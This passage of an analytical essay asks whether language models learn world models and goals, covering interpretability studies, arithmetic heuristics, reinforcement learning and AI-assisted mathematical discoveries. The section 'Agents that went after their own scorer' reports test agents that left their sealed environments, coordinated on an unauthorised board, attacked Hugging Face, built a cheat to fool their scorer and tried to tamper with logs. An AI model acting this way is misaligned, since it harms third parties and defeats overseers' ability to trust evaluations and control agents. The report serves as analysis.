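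This shows that a network trained only to predict can learn a force law, so the original failure wasn't an inherent limit of prediction. But Liu and colleagues chose these changes knowing what they wanted the network to find. They also used a simpler problem, with one planet and the same strength of gravity in every example, so the network couldn't have learned how gravity depends on mass.

### Tracing the steps inside Claude

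Othello-GPT and the Manhattan networks each learned a single kind of sequence. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model from Anthropic, using a method detailed in a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*. Single neurons in a language model usually respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers trained a replacement for part of the model, built from 30 million "features" that are easier to interpret. One feature might respond to mentions of Texas, for example. They traced which features influenced which others on a given prompt, then tested the result by editing the original model.

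When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered Austin. The trace showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin", so the answer did not come just from memorising a similar sentence. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered Sacramento. They also found a more direct route from Dallas to Austin that operates alongside the two-step one.

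The researchers also found planning in poetry. Given a line ending in "grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line that ended in "habit" and had different words leading up to it. In 25 other poems, they activated features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and 70% of the new lines ended in the chosen word. Training a model to predict one token at a time evidently doesn't prevent it from preparing for a later one. Still, the researchers found planned words in only about half the poems they examined, either because the model was improvising in the rest or because their tools missed the plan.

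For 36 + 59, the model used two sets of features in parallel. One estimated that the sum was near 92, and the other used the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that it ended in 5. Together these give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones and carrying the 1, which it had learned from people's explanations but had not used.

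The final-digit feature also became active when the model was predicting the year of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume came out in 1960, so the year of a volume is 1959 plus its number, in this case 1995. The model had learned a piece of arithmetic and used it in a reference list, which contained no explicit addition.

These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and even those explanations capture only a small part of what the model does. The edits are the most convincing evidence, because they change the original model's answers as the explanation predicts.

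### Arithmetic from many partial rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found a similar patchwork in four open models. For the problem 226 − 68, one neuron in Llama 3 8B responds because the answer is between 150 and 180, and slightly raises the probability of every number in that range. Other neurons respond to other patterns, such as an even first number. No single neuron computes the answer, but enough of them raise the probability of 158 to make it the model's most likely output. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics", neither a general algorithm nor a memorised table of sums.

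About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of the total, were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance, and the researchers could match 91% of these to a recognisable rule. Switching off all the neurons for one rule reduced accuracy by an average of 29 points on problems where the rule applied and had a smaller effect on other problems. The model still got many of the affected problems right because several rules support each answer.

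This helps explain why models make odd mistakes in arithmetic. When the model got a problem wrong, the relevant rules were usually there, but on average they supported the right answer slightly less than on problems it got right. Column subtraction, done correctly, works for any pair of numbers. However, Nikankin and colleagues tested models that had to answer at once and read a number such as 226 as a single token, which makes column methods difficult. Their results don't apply directly to a model that writes out its working or uses a calculator.

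### Representations that a model doesn't use

Probes are less convincing for ordinary language than for Othello, because a word carries so much information about the words that tend to appear near it. Texts about Marseille mention boats, sunshine and Provence, so a probe may be able to estimate the city's location from a language model's activations even if the model has no map of the world. Some researchers take such estimates as evidence that it has one. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) reran four published analyses with static word embeddings in place of the model's activations. These embeddings give each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that appear near it, so they can't represent a situation as it develops. Any claim based on a probe alone should have to pass this check. The check is less of a problem for the Othello results, which depend on the order of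 the moves and are also supported by edits.

A network can also represent information that has no effect on its answer. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) calls such representations "inert" and those that help produce the answer "deployable". It studies structures that models learn from a prompt rather than from training, and finds that even the best reasoning models used them only imperfectly in later tasks. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) reports that including a few worked examples can help, which suggests that some failures occur because the model doesn't use information it already has.

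### What a goal-reaching agent must have learned

*General agents contain world models* proves that any agent that can reach a wide enough range of goals must have learned to predict its environment, even if nobody gave it a planner or trained it to make predictions.

The theorem assumes a world with a finite number of states, all visible to the agent, and fixed probabilities for what each action does. A goal may have several steps, or offer a choice, such as "repair the machine or find an engineer". The agent doesn't have to be perfect. For every goal of up to n steps, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If P is the true probability that an action leads to a particular result, then an observer who sees only the agent's choices can calculate an estimate P̂ that satisfies:

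|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The proof gives the agent either-or goals. Suppose we want to know how likely a push is to open a stiff door. We let the agent succeed over 100 pushes by opening the door either at most k times or more than k times, but it must commit to one option at the start. If, as we raise k, the agent switches from "more than" to "at most" at about 30, it is acting as if each push has a 30% chance of working. For P = 0.3, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the formula guarantees an estimate within about 7 percentage points. With goals a hundred times as long, the error shrinks to less than 1 point.

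Agents that optimize only the result of their next action are an exception. Their choices can be perfect without revealing any of these probabilities, so they needn't have learned them. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, the estimates of these probabilities became more accurate as the agent learned to reach longer goals. This happened even though the agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions.

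The either-or goals are also the weak point of the argument, because they are close to bets on how often something will happen. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) notes that they mainly require the agent to judge which of two events is more likely, not to move intelligently around its world. An agent that is good at such bets must have learned the odds, so the theorem is less surprising than it sounds. The same paper extends the result to agents that choose partly at random and, with exceptions, to agents that see only part of their world. If every state looks the same to the agent, for example, its best choices may not depend on the true probabilities, so nobody can recover them from its behaviour.

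The 2025 theorem also requires an agent to have less causal knowledge than Richens and Everitt's does, because an agent can pursue new goals in unchanged surroundings without having learned which of two simultaneous events causes the other. It shows only that the information is present in the agent's choices, not that the agent plans with it. Whether it applies to a particular language model depends on how reliably that model achieves goals that take many steps. The result is still a problem for critics who think that a world model has to be built in.

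### What "statistical" does and doesn't rule out

Calling a language model "statistical" describes how it learns without specifying what it learns, though people often use the word to mean that the model contains only correlations between words. In the Othello games, the probability of the next move depends on the state of the board, which never appears in the data. A network that computes the board state can match those probabilities better than one that doesn't, so training on statistics alone favours representing the board.

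The same reasoning suggests where such models will have gaps. Pretraining rewards a distinction only if it improves predictions. Two Othello boards can have different discs but the same legal moves, so a network gains less from telling them apart. When Vafa and colleagues further trained networks to output the board, their boards often contained errors but still had the same legal moves as the real ones. Similarly, a network that can predict an elliptical orbit gains little from calculating the gravitational force. Some features of the world may never affect the text enough for a model to learn them.

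Finding simple rules inside a model doesn't show that the whole model only imitates. Gilestro makes a similar point about the brain, where no single region understands language by itself. If a system could understand things only if its parts did, people wouldn't understand anything either. But parts that work together on familiar problems may not do so on unfamiliar ones.

That lack of a guarantee is the best reason to care that a model is statistical. The random-walk network had learned Manhattan's streets very well, but nothing guaranteed that it would use its learned map correctly at each corner. An ordinary route finder looks up the available streets every time, so it can't send a driver down a street that isn't on its map.

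## Whether trained skill goes beyond the source text

If a model works from partial rules learned from its training text, it should do worse on unusual problems, even when they are no harder than the usual ones. Researchers have tested this by changing a detail in familiar problems, and the early results mostly favoured the critics. But the mimicry objection is a stronger claim, that training on people's text can't produce a system more skilled than those people.

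### Familiar problems with a detail changed

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. People often use rot-13, which has a shift of 13, to hide puzzle answers and spoilers on the web. Rot-12 is no harder to decode but appears less than a hundredth as often. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, gave GPT-4 the same sentence in both ciphers. It correctly decoded the rot-13 version as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning," but decoded the rot-12 version as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

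GPT-4's accuracy also depended on the content of the encoded message. McCoy and colleagues took 100 sentences from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They replaced some words with unlikely ones of the same length, producing "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?", and then shuffled the words into nonsense. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the original sentences from rot-13 but only 13% of the shuffled ones, although shifting each letter back 13 places works equally well on both.

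The researchers had predicted this from Bayes' rule:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor on the right measures how well a reading fits the coded letters, and the second measures how likely that reading is as a piece of text. The second factor makes no difference for a perfect decoder, because only one reading fits, but it matters when more than one does. Suppose "jungle" fits the letters nine times as well as "bridge", but "bridge" is a hundred times as likely in that sentence. Then "bridge" is about eleven times as likely overall.

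GPT-4 showed the same bias in arithmetic. It correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. When the instruction was to multiply by 7/5 and add 31, it gave 457.6 instead of 490.2.

McCoy and colleagues claimed only that unlikely tasks and answers are harder for language models, not that the models can't handle them, and they mostly used the simplest possible prompts. Having a model write out its steps helps but doesn't remove the bias. In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024), GPT-4's accuracy at decoding ciphers step by step still ranged from 26% to 70% depending on how likely the answer was. McCoy and colleagues later tested o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It did far better, especially on rare versions of common tasks, but was still more accurate when the task or answer was likely.

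*GSM-Symbolic* (2024) made similar changes to school word problems. The researchers turned questions from a popular benchmark into templates so they could change the names and numbers but keep the reasoning the same. Every model they tested did worse when only the numbers changed. They also added irrelevant clauses. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but some models subtracted the five smaller kiwis. Clauses like this lowered accuracy by up to 65 percentage points.

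The kiwi mistake is a good example of mimicry, because nearly every number in a textbook problem has a use. But children who have done many textbook problems can make the same mistake, so it shows that a model learned a convention too well, not that it can't reason at all.

### Long puzzles and long answers

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) tested reasoning models on puzzles that researchers can make longer without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for N disks takes 2^N − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 1,023 for ten. The models did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy collapsed as the puzzles grew. Giving them the algorithm didn't help on the Tower of Hanoi or on Checker Jumping, which is probably much rarer in training text.

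Critics of the study pointed to the length of the answers. A solution for 15 disks has 32,767 moves, which would take more than 160,000 tokens to write out even at five tokens a move. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) instead asked for a short program that prints the solution. In preliminary tests, several of the same models did this with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens. They could therefore state the method, although they may have recalled the program, which appears in many textbooks.

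The River Crossing test, in which pairs of travellers share a small boat, had a worse flaw. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) notes that some of the puzzles had no solution, so the models couldn't have passed. *The Illusion of Thinking* replies that the models had already failed on smaller River Crossing puzzles that do have solutions.

That reply is fair, and the study did find a real weakness in carrying out many steps by hand. But a small error rate per move is enough to make accuracy collapse. A ten-disk tower takes at least 1,023 moves, so a system that makes each move correctly 99.9% of the time will finish without a mistake in only about 36% of attempts. People who know the algorithm would also make a mistake somewhere in that many moves.

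The models in these studies are now old, and their scores are weak evidence of what current systems can do. But much stronger models still have some skill that depends on familiar wording. GPT-5.2, for example, changed its answer to a causal question when Clarke and colleagues deleted "hard" from "hard-working". This kind of skill can exist alongside skill that no source text contains.

### How an imitator can beat everyone it imitates

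Suppose a network learns chess only by predicting the moves of mediocre players. In some position, these players find the only good move 40% of the time and make each of six different blunders 10% of the time. A network that predicts them perfectly will give the good move a probability of 0.4. A program that picks moves at random according to these probabilities plays as badly as they do.

A program can also sharpen the probabilities before drawing. It raises each one to the power 1/T, where T is called the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

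q(move) = p(move)^(1/T) / Σ p(other move)^(1/T), summed over all moves

At a temperature of 1 the probabilities stay the same. At 0.5 the good move's probability rises from 40% to 73%, and at 0.25 it reaches about 98%. The program now plays this position better than any of the people it learned from, although its training rewarded only imitation. This happens because the players' mistakes are spread over different moves, which leaves the good move as the most common choice, and lowering the temperature favors the most common choice.

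Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Transcendence* that low temperatures can have this effect and demonstrated it with networks trained on human chess games. Networks trained on players rated up to 1,000 or 1,300 reached a rating of about 1,500, roughly the level of a decent amateur. A network trained on players rated up to 1,500 didn't surpass them, probably because their games contained less of the useful kind of variety.

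The method works only when people's errors differ. If 60% of the players fall for the same trap, a model sampled at low temperature will make that mistake almost every time. The method also can't find a good move that hardly anybody plays. Voting therefore explains how a predictor can be more reliable than its sources, but not how it could solve a problem that none of them could.

A model also learns from far more people than any one person could. If one community knows a theorem that another needs for a problem, a model trained on the writing of both may be the first able to connect the theorem to the problem. That connection goes beyond the source text, since no text contains it.

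### Rewarding the result

Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards removes the ceiling from the objective itself. If r(y) is 1 when the checker accepts an answer y and 0 when it doesn't, training tries to maximise the average reward:

average reward = Σ p(y | problem) × r(y), summed over all possible answers

Suppose people who post answers to some problem are right 30% of the time. A network trained to predict their posts scores best by giving right answers a total probability of 0.3. If it is instead rewarded for right answers, its average reward is highest when they have a total probability of 1, however it reaches them. Systems such as DeepMind's AlphaProof use a proof checker to determine the reward, so they can learn from problems with no published solution.

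The imitation stage still matters because the model has to succeed sometimes before it can learn from success. If it tries a problem 16 times with a one-in-a-thousand chance on each attempt, there is only about a 1.6% chance that any attempt succeeds. If they all fail, the reward doesn't show which was best. Pretraining gives the model a starting point from which some attempts work.

The reward also depends on what the checker examines. A program that checks only the final number will reward bad reasoning that happens to produce the right one. If a model finds a way to make the checker accept a wrong answer, training will reward that too.

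### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) argues that this kind of training mostly draws out what pretraining put in. Its researchers compared models before and after reinforcement learning with a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. For a problem that a model solves with probability p on each attempt:

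pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The trained models solved more of the problems when they had one try at each (k = 1), but the original models solved more when k was large.

A hypothetical example shows how training could make a model more reliable on a single attempt but able to solve fewer problems overall. A base model solves each of ten problems 5% of the time. After training, it solves six of them 90% of the time and never solves the other four. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 5% to 54%. But with 100 attempts at each problem, the base model would solve more than 99% of the problems on average, while the trained model would solve about 60%.

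The study also found that the base models could already produce the trained models' lines of reasoning. Distillation, which means learning from a stronger model's answers, did add new patterns. This result counts against the view that reinforcement learning is the source of new ability and imitation only copies.

Others dispute this conclusion. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training on easier tasks to prepare for harder ones can give a model abilities its base model lacks. Nvidia's 2025 paper on ProRL, a much longer course of reinforcement learning, reported that the trained model solved some tasks the base model failed no matter how many attempts it had.

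Pass@k also overstates the base model's ability when answers are easy to guess. If every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, a program that guesses at random has about a 63% chance of getting a problem right at least once in 1,000 tries, even though it can't solve the problem in any useful sense.

For long arguments, the difference between drawing out an ability and adding one becomes fairly small. Suppose a proof has 20 steps and the base model gets each step right half the time. It will complete the proof about once in a million attempts. If training raises the success rate to 95% per step, the model will complete the proof 36% of the time. Strictly speaking, the base model could already produce every step and the whole proof, but in practice nobody would have got the proof from it. A language model gives some tiny probability to every string of tokens, including every undiscovered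 theorem, so the fact that the base model could have produced a proof doesn't show that training added nothing.

### The unit distance problem

The mathematics of 2026 is a harder test than any benchmark, because no training text contained the answers. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a square grid with a spacing of 1, most points have four neighbours at distance 1. But 25 is both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4², so most points in a large grid have twelve others at distance 5, and shrinking the grid by a factor of five makes those distances 1. By choosing numbers that can be written as a sum of two squares in more and more ways, Erdős got n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant. The term C/log log n approaches zero as n grows. He conjectured that no arrangement could do substantially better, and most experts believed him.

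In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. It showed that for infinitely many n, some arrangement of n points in the plane has at least n^(1+δ) unit distances, for a fixed δ greater than zero. The mathematician Will Sawin has since shown that δ can be 0.014. OpenAI (2026) describes the model as a general-purpose reasoning system, not specially trained for mathematics, that it was testing on a collection of Erdős problems.

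The idea starts from the fact that the grid's points are the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. Many larger number systems extend the whole numbers in a similar way, and each has a degree, which is its number of dimensions. Erdős's method in effect stays in one system and uses more and more primes, while the model's proof keeps the primes fixed and uses systems of higher and higher degree. At degree d, the proof gets roughly at most A^d points and at least B^d unit distances, where A and B are constants and B is bigger than A. The number of unit distances is then at least the number of points raised to the power log B / log A, which stays above 1 however large d becomes. Points from a high-dimensional system can still be drawn in the plane, because each number in the system corresponds to an ordinary complex number.

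Nine mathematicians checked and simplified the argument, then assessed it in Alon, Bloom and colleagues' *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026). Most of the parts were already in the literature. Number theorists had known for decades how to build infinite towers of suitable number systems, and a well-known earlier paper had used a related trick to produce the special elements the proof needs. The new step was to let the degree of these number systems grow without limit in this problem.

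That step is less obvious than it sounds. Sawin explains that the natural generalisation, which replaces the Gaussian integers with another fixed number system, gives exactly Erdős's old bound whichever system you pick. So the first thing a mathematician would try gives no evidence that larger systems help. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample using number systems of bounded degree and failed. He had thought of increasing the degree, but considered it "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out.

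The mathematicians drew somewhat different conclusions about the model. Arul Shankar, who read an account of its reasoning, thought it showed that such systems can have "original ingenious ideas". Melanie Matchett Wood thought that a group with the right expertise would have found the counterexample if it had worked on the problem for a similar time. Nobody had a reason to assemble such a group, since hardly anyone doubted the conjecture. She also pointed out that the result doesn't show the many times AI has produced an incorrect proof. Those failures matter a great deal when deciding how far to trust the next claim, but less when deciding whether imitation limits what AI can do, since one clear success is enough to show that it can exceed that limit.

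Timothy Gowers proposed estimating the problem's difficulty from the hints an expert would need to reconstruct the proof. If the hints take k bits and the expert then needs time t, the difficulty is something like 2^k + t, because an expert without hints could try all 2^k possible hint sequences. "Look for a counterexample" is nearly a one-bit hint, though a surprising one here. Another hint would be to try number systems of increasing degree. Gowers guessed that the full list was fairly short, and shorter than the list for a celebrated human proof about a related distance problem.

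He admitted he was relieved that the model had found a disproof, because he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky. A proof would probably have needed "a major new idea". Even so, he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, without hesitation, and he expected AI to produce results that would be hard to explain away.

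### A counterexample that anyone can check

The Jacobian conjecture concerns functions that take several complex numbers and return the same number of outputs, each calculated by a polynomial. If such a function never squashes a small region flat, it can be reversed locally, which means that nearby inputs always give different outputs. The conjecture was that it can then also be reversed globally, so that no two inputs, however far apart, give the same output.

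In July 2026, work with Anthropic's model Fable led to a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a function of three variables. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) verified it with a proof checker in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, and they credit Levent Alpöge with announcing it and Akhil Mathew with prompting the question. The function is locally reversible everywhere, but a reader can check by hand that the inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give the output (−1/4, 0, 0). The conjecture is still open for two variables.

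The mathematician Terence Tao doubts that anyone would have found the function by brute force. In his blog post *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), he explains that the function's polynomials have degree seven, and that for such a function to qualify as a counterexample, more than a thousand coefficients must cancel to zero at once. There are far fewer coefficients to adjust than conditions to meet, so a random search would be hopeless.

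After the discovery, people found a geometric explanation. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. A typical cubic has three roots, and any of them could have come from the linear factor, so three different pairs give the same product. But if you change a pair slightly, you can still tell which root belongs to the linear factor, because it stays away from the other two. Multiplication is therefore reversible locally and three-to-one globally, as a counterexample must be. The hard part is cutting the space of pairs down to three dimensions so that the result is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. One kind of cut works, and Tao says he has no fully satisfying geometric reason why.

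The ingredients here are more elementary than those of the unit distance proof, but the function was new. Unlike towers of number systems, the explanation wasn't already in the literature for mathematicians to apply. They worked it out afterwards from an example the AI had helped to find.

### The Unique Games proof

The Unique Games Conjecture is about puzzles with many variables and many constraints. Each constraint links two variables so that the value of one determines the value of the other. If all the constraints can hold at once, the puzzle is easy, since you can try each value for one variable and follow the consequences. The difficulty starts when a few constraints have to fail. The conjecture is that, if the variables have enough possible values, it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles in which 99% of the constraints can hold together from puzzles in which not even 1% can. (NP-hard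 problems are at least as hard as a huge class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method.) Under the conjecture, the same holds if 99% is replaced by any percentage closer to 100, and 1% by any percentage closer to 0, as long as neither reaches the limit.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published a proof of a major conjecture, the kind of result that Gowers had been relieved not to see in May. The proof came with a version for the proof checker Lean and was part of a release covering 372 families of problems. Rumours of the proof had already pushed three computer scientists to publish a milestone result of their own, according to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026).

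In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) published the first impressions of his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years. She found the paper almost unreadable without AI help, with irrelevant citations and scattered key claims, but she was struck by its central construction. Proofs in this area use a code, which writes each possible value as a long string so that checking a few positions can detect cheating. Researchers had relied on a few standard codes. The new proof, in her words, "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test", built up recursively. She suspects that a more natural proof may exist that uses a known code.

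Xie (2026) reaches a similar verdict in *What the Machine Invented*, a survey of 38 of the 372 families. Xie used AI to read each proof and search the literature for earlier versions of its main devices, so the judgements of novelty are provisional. Xie rates the code-and-test construction as new. The construction allows the proof to use an existing theorem unchanged, so even this proof combines a new object with older human mathematics.

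Across the 38 families, Xie often finds an established method applied where nobody had used it before. For example, one proof applies a 2009 theorem about circuits to a problem about prime factors. Xie also finds cases of rediscovery without citation, and no new theory on the scale of the most important ones mathematicians have built in the last century.

Training on human text does not limit a system to the skill of the people who wrote it. Experts who had read the same literature spent decades on the problems these systems solved, and the Unique Games proof contains a construction that specialists didn't recognise from any of it. A critic can still say that the systems mostly recombine what people wrote, which is true of the unit distance proof and of most human research. The results also don't show whether a model trained only to predict could have done the same, since OpenAI's reasoning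 models also learn by reinforcement.

### Sutton's case that language models lack goals

Sutton could accept all of this, since he told Patel that a model can have a goal in mathematics. His main argument is that a goal lets a learner correct itself. He considers a goal the essence of intelligence because it makes some actions right and others wrong, so the learner can check its beliefs against what happens. A learner can also correct itself by predicting what the world will do and comparing the prediction with the result. Sutton told Patel that without a goal or such predictions, "There's no ground truth".

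Sutton argued that when a chatbot replies to someone, it makes no prediction about how that person will respond. Patel objected that you can ask the model what the user might say next and get a sensible answer. Sutton replied that answering a question about the future isn't the same as expecting something, because a system that expects something is surprised when it doesn't happen, and changes as a result.

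Sutton wants systems that keep learning from their own experience for as long as they run. He isn't arguing for writing goals and knowledge into a program by hand, which he has opposed since his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". His criticism of chatbots is largely correct about continual learning. A model's weights usually stay fixed after a company releases it, and a surprising reply from one user doesn't change them.

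A system can adapt without changing its weights. Lampinen's network ran experiments in worlds it had not encountered in training and acted on the results, with no further training. A goal also doesn't have to come from a reward. The Manhattan network acquired its "goal compass" just by learning to predict routes. The compass is a goal in a modest sense, because it represents an end point and steers the output towards that point.

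### Agents that went after their own scorer

An incident in July 2026 provides much stronger evidence of learned goals. OpenAI was testing how well agents, which are models that take actions on computers over many steps, could break into software. In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent was supposed to work alone in a sealed-off environment. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages on a board that OpenAI hadn't authorised, and some 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models.

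METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's offices with Greenblatt, a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that within four hours the agents had developed a cheat that worked on every ExploitGym task. They then spent days coordinating research into how to make the scorer accept it, and tried to tamper with logs. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the motive METR reconstructed was to find out how the scorer had been programmed.

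This behaviour is hard to describe without mentioning a goal. The agents kept working towards the same result for days and switched methods when one failed. They also had the ground truth that Sutton says language models lack, because each attempt to fool the scorer either worked or didn't.

The instructions don't seem to account for the agents' goal. OpenAI had given the agents tasks and a scorer, but the task was to break into the test software, and the agents put a great deal of work into something else that would produce a good score. Training that rewards whatever a checker accepts would be expected to lead to this behavior, although the incident alone isn't enough to show that training was the cause.

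Another possibility is that the agents were imitating hackers they had read about in web text, which may have influenced the style of their messages. They still had to find out how this scorer worked, because no text described it. If an agent imitates a determined hacker well enough to keep adapting to a new target for several days, the practical effect is the same as if it were one.

The evidence about motive is also imperfect, because an agent's record of what it was doing isn't always reliable. According to noze, 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. The agents also didn't all behave alike, since around 500 of those on the message board stayed out of the attack.

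Unlike a route finder, the agents had no stored goal that the investigators could look up. The investigators had to infer the motive from what the agents wrote and did, including more than 70,000 messages on the board.

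## The case for building goals and rules in explicitly

If OpenAI's agents had stored their goal in a labelled place in the program, the investigators could have looked it up instead of piecing it together from 70,000 messages. Being able to look up a goal is part of the appeal of hybrid systems today, but the classic argument for symbolic structure came from cognitive science and tried to explain why human thought is so orderly.

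### John loves the girl

*Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 attack on neural networks as a theory of the mind, points out that anyone who can say in English that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John. Someone who had only memorised sentences from a phrase book might be able to say the first and not the second. Fodor and Pylyshyn call this connection between abilities systematicity. They expected most animals to have it too, so that an animal that could learn to pick the picture where the square is larger than the triangle could also learn to pick the one where the triangle is larger.

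They explain this by saying that thoughts, like sentences, have parts. The two thoughts about John and the girl contain the same parts in a different arrangement, so a mind that can build one can build the other.

They illustrate this with two machines that infer A from "A and B". The symbolic machine has a rule for writing down P whenever it finds an expression of the form "P and Q". The rule works for any P and Q, however long, because "A and B" literally contains "A". The network has a node labelled "A and B", a node labelled "A" and a connection between them. The labels are only there for the reader, and training made the connection strong. Inferring C from "C and D" requires a separate connection.

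Fodor and Pylyshyn accept that a network could be systematic if it were wired up to work as a symbolic machine, but they say it would then describe the mind's hardware, not how the mind thinks. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, replied that researchers had often tried to represent structure in networks, so a lack of structure couldn't be what divided the two camps.

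Language models have since learned some reusable parts without anyone designing them. For instance, Claude used the same mechanism to name Austin as the capital of Texas and Sacramento as the capital of California. The symbolic machine's remaining advantage over Claude is that its rule applies every time.

### Copying odd numbers

Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, listed ten weaknesses of the technique, including its need for large amounts of data and its opacity. He thought that many of them came from a failure he had found in 1997. He had trained small networks to copy binary numbers from input to output, using only even numbers. The networks learned to copy these and some even numbers they hadn't seen, but given 1111 (15), they returned 1110 (14).

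The last binary digit of an even number is always 0. In this kind of training, the change to a weight is proportional to the activity of the input it comes from:

change in weight = −(learning rate) × (error signal) × (input activity)

The input for the last digit was 0 in every example, so the weights leading from it never changed, and the network learned to put 0 in the last place of every answer. Extra layers didn't help. A programmer would write f(x) = x, where the variable x can stand for any number, odd or even.

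In *The Next Decade in AI*, Marcus (2020) describes how such rules work. A program has variables, the values they can take, a way to bind a value to a variable, and operations that work on whatever value the variable holds. The instruction y = x + 2 therefore gives the right answer even for numbers nobody has tried. Marcus considers this the only known way to handle abstract knowledge reliably, but says it does not explain learning. Neural networks do, so he wants hybrids that combine the two.

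The 1997 experiment clearly demonstrates the problem, but solving it requires less built-in structure than Marcus suggests. He notes himself that image-recognition networks avoid one version of it by using the same weights at every position, so they can recognise a circle in a corner where they have never seen one. Language models also reuse their weights at every position in a text. This builds in a general assumption that positions are alike, which is much less than a rule for each task. Familiarity can still affect performance, as GPT-4's trouble with rot-12 showed.

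Marcus also wanted systems to keep a running record of the situation. When he told GPT-2 that six frogs were on a log, two left and three joined, it put the total at seventeen. When he told it he had left his clothes at the dry cleaner's and asked where they were, its answer was his mom's house. GPT-2 gave the right kind of answer each time, a number and then a place, but hadn't kept track of the frogs or the clothes. A simple program would store the number 6 and update it to 4 and then 7. Marcus's central claim was that AI systems would keep failing in this way without detailed internal models of this sort.

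Current chatbots handle such questions easily. This doesn't refute Marcus, because they may have learned to keep a record, as Othello-GPT learned to keep track of the board. He anticipated this, writing that if a successful network turned out to contain parts that work like variables and bindings, it would be a victory for symbol manipulation as well. That's reasonable as a claim about how intelligence works, but it weakens the case for hybrids, because it means a system that needs a model of the world can learn one without anyone writing it in.

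Writing one also takes an enormous amount of work. Doug Lenat started the Cyc project in 1984 to put common sense into logical form, and it now holds more than 25 million statements, according to Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* Cyc could draw subtle conclusions about what the characters in *Romeo and Juliet* knew and intended, but only after people had translated the plot into logic by hand. Marcus treats Cyc as proof that such reasoning is possible and as a warning about how much work it takes. He expects future systems to learn most of their knowledge.

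### Ways to join the parts

*Neuro-symbolic AI for Predictive Maintenance (PdM)* (2026) describes computer scientist Henry Kautz's classification of hybrid systems into six types. The differences that matter most here are which part, neural or symbolic, calls the other and whether the rules remain separate from the network.

A network can call a solver. LINC, a 2023 system, uses a language model to translate a puzzle from English into formal logic, then passes the translation to a theorem prover. It repeats the translation several times and takes a majority vote. The prover's logic is sound, so the main risk is a wrong translation. When Marcus and Lenat asked GPT-3 to translate a question about touching a blue object in Paris on a certain date, the result looked impressive but implied that the date was touching the object.

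A solver can also call a network, as AlphaGo does to pick out promising moves. In a related design, a network turns a picture into a list of objects and their positions, and a symbolic program answers questions about the list.

Finally, programmers can compile rules into the network itself. To encode "if A and B, then C", they can connect inputs a and b to a unit that switches on when

a + b > 1.5

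A designer can build a rule into a network by setting a unit's starting weights so that, with inputs of 0 or 1, it activates only when both inputs are 1. The network can then learn from data, starting from the rule. But training may change the weights until the unit no longer obeys the rule. d'Avila Garcez (2025), in *Neurosymbolic AI*, counts this as an advantage because data can correct a bad rule, but it is a drawback if the rule was supposed to be a guarantee.

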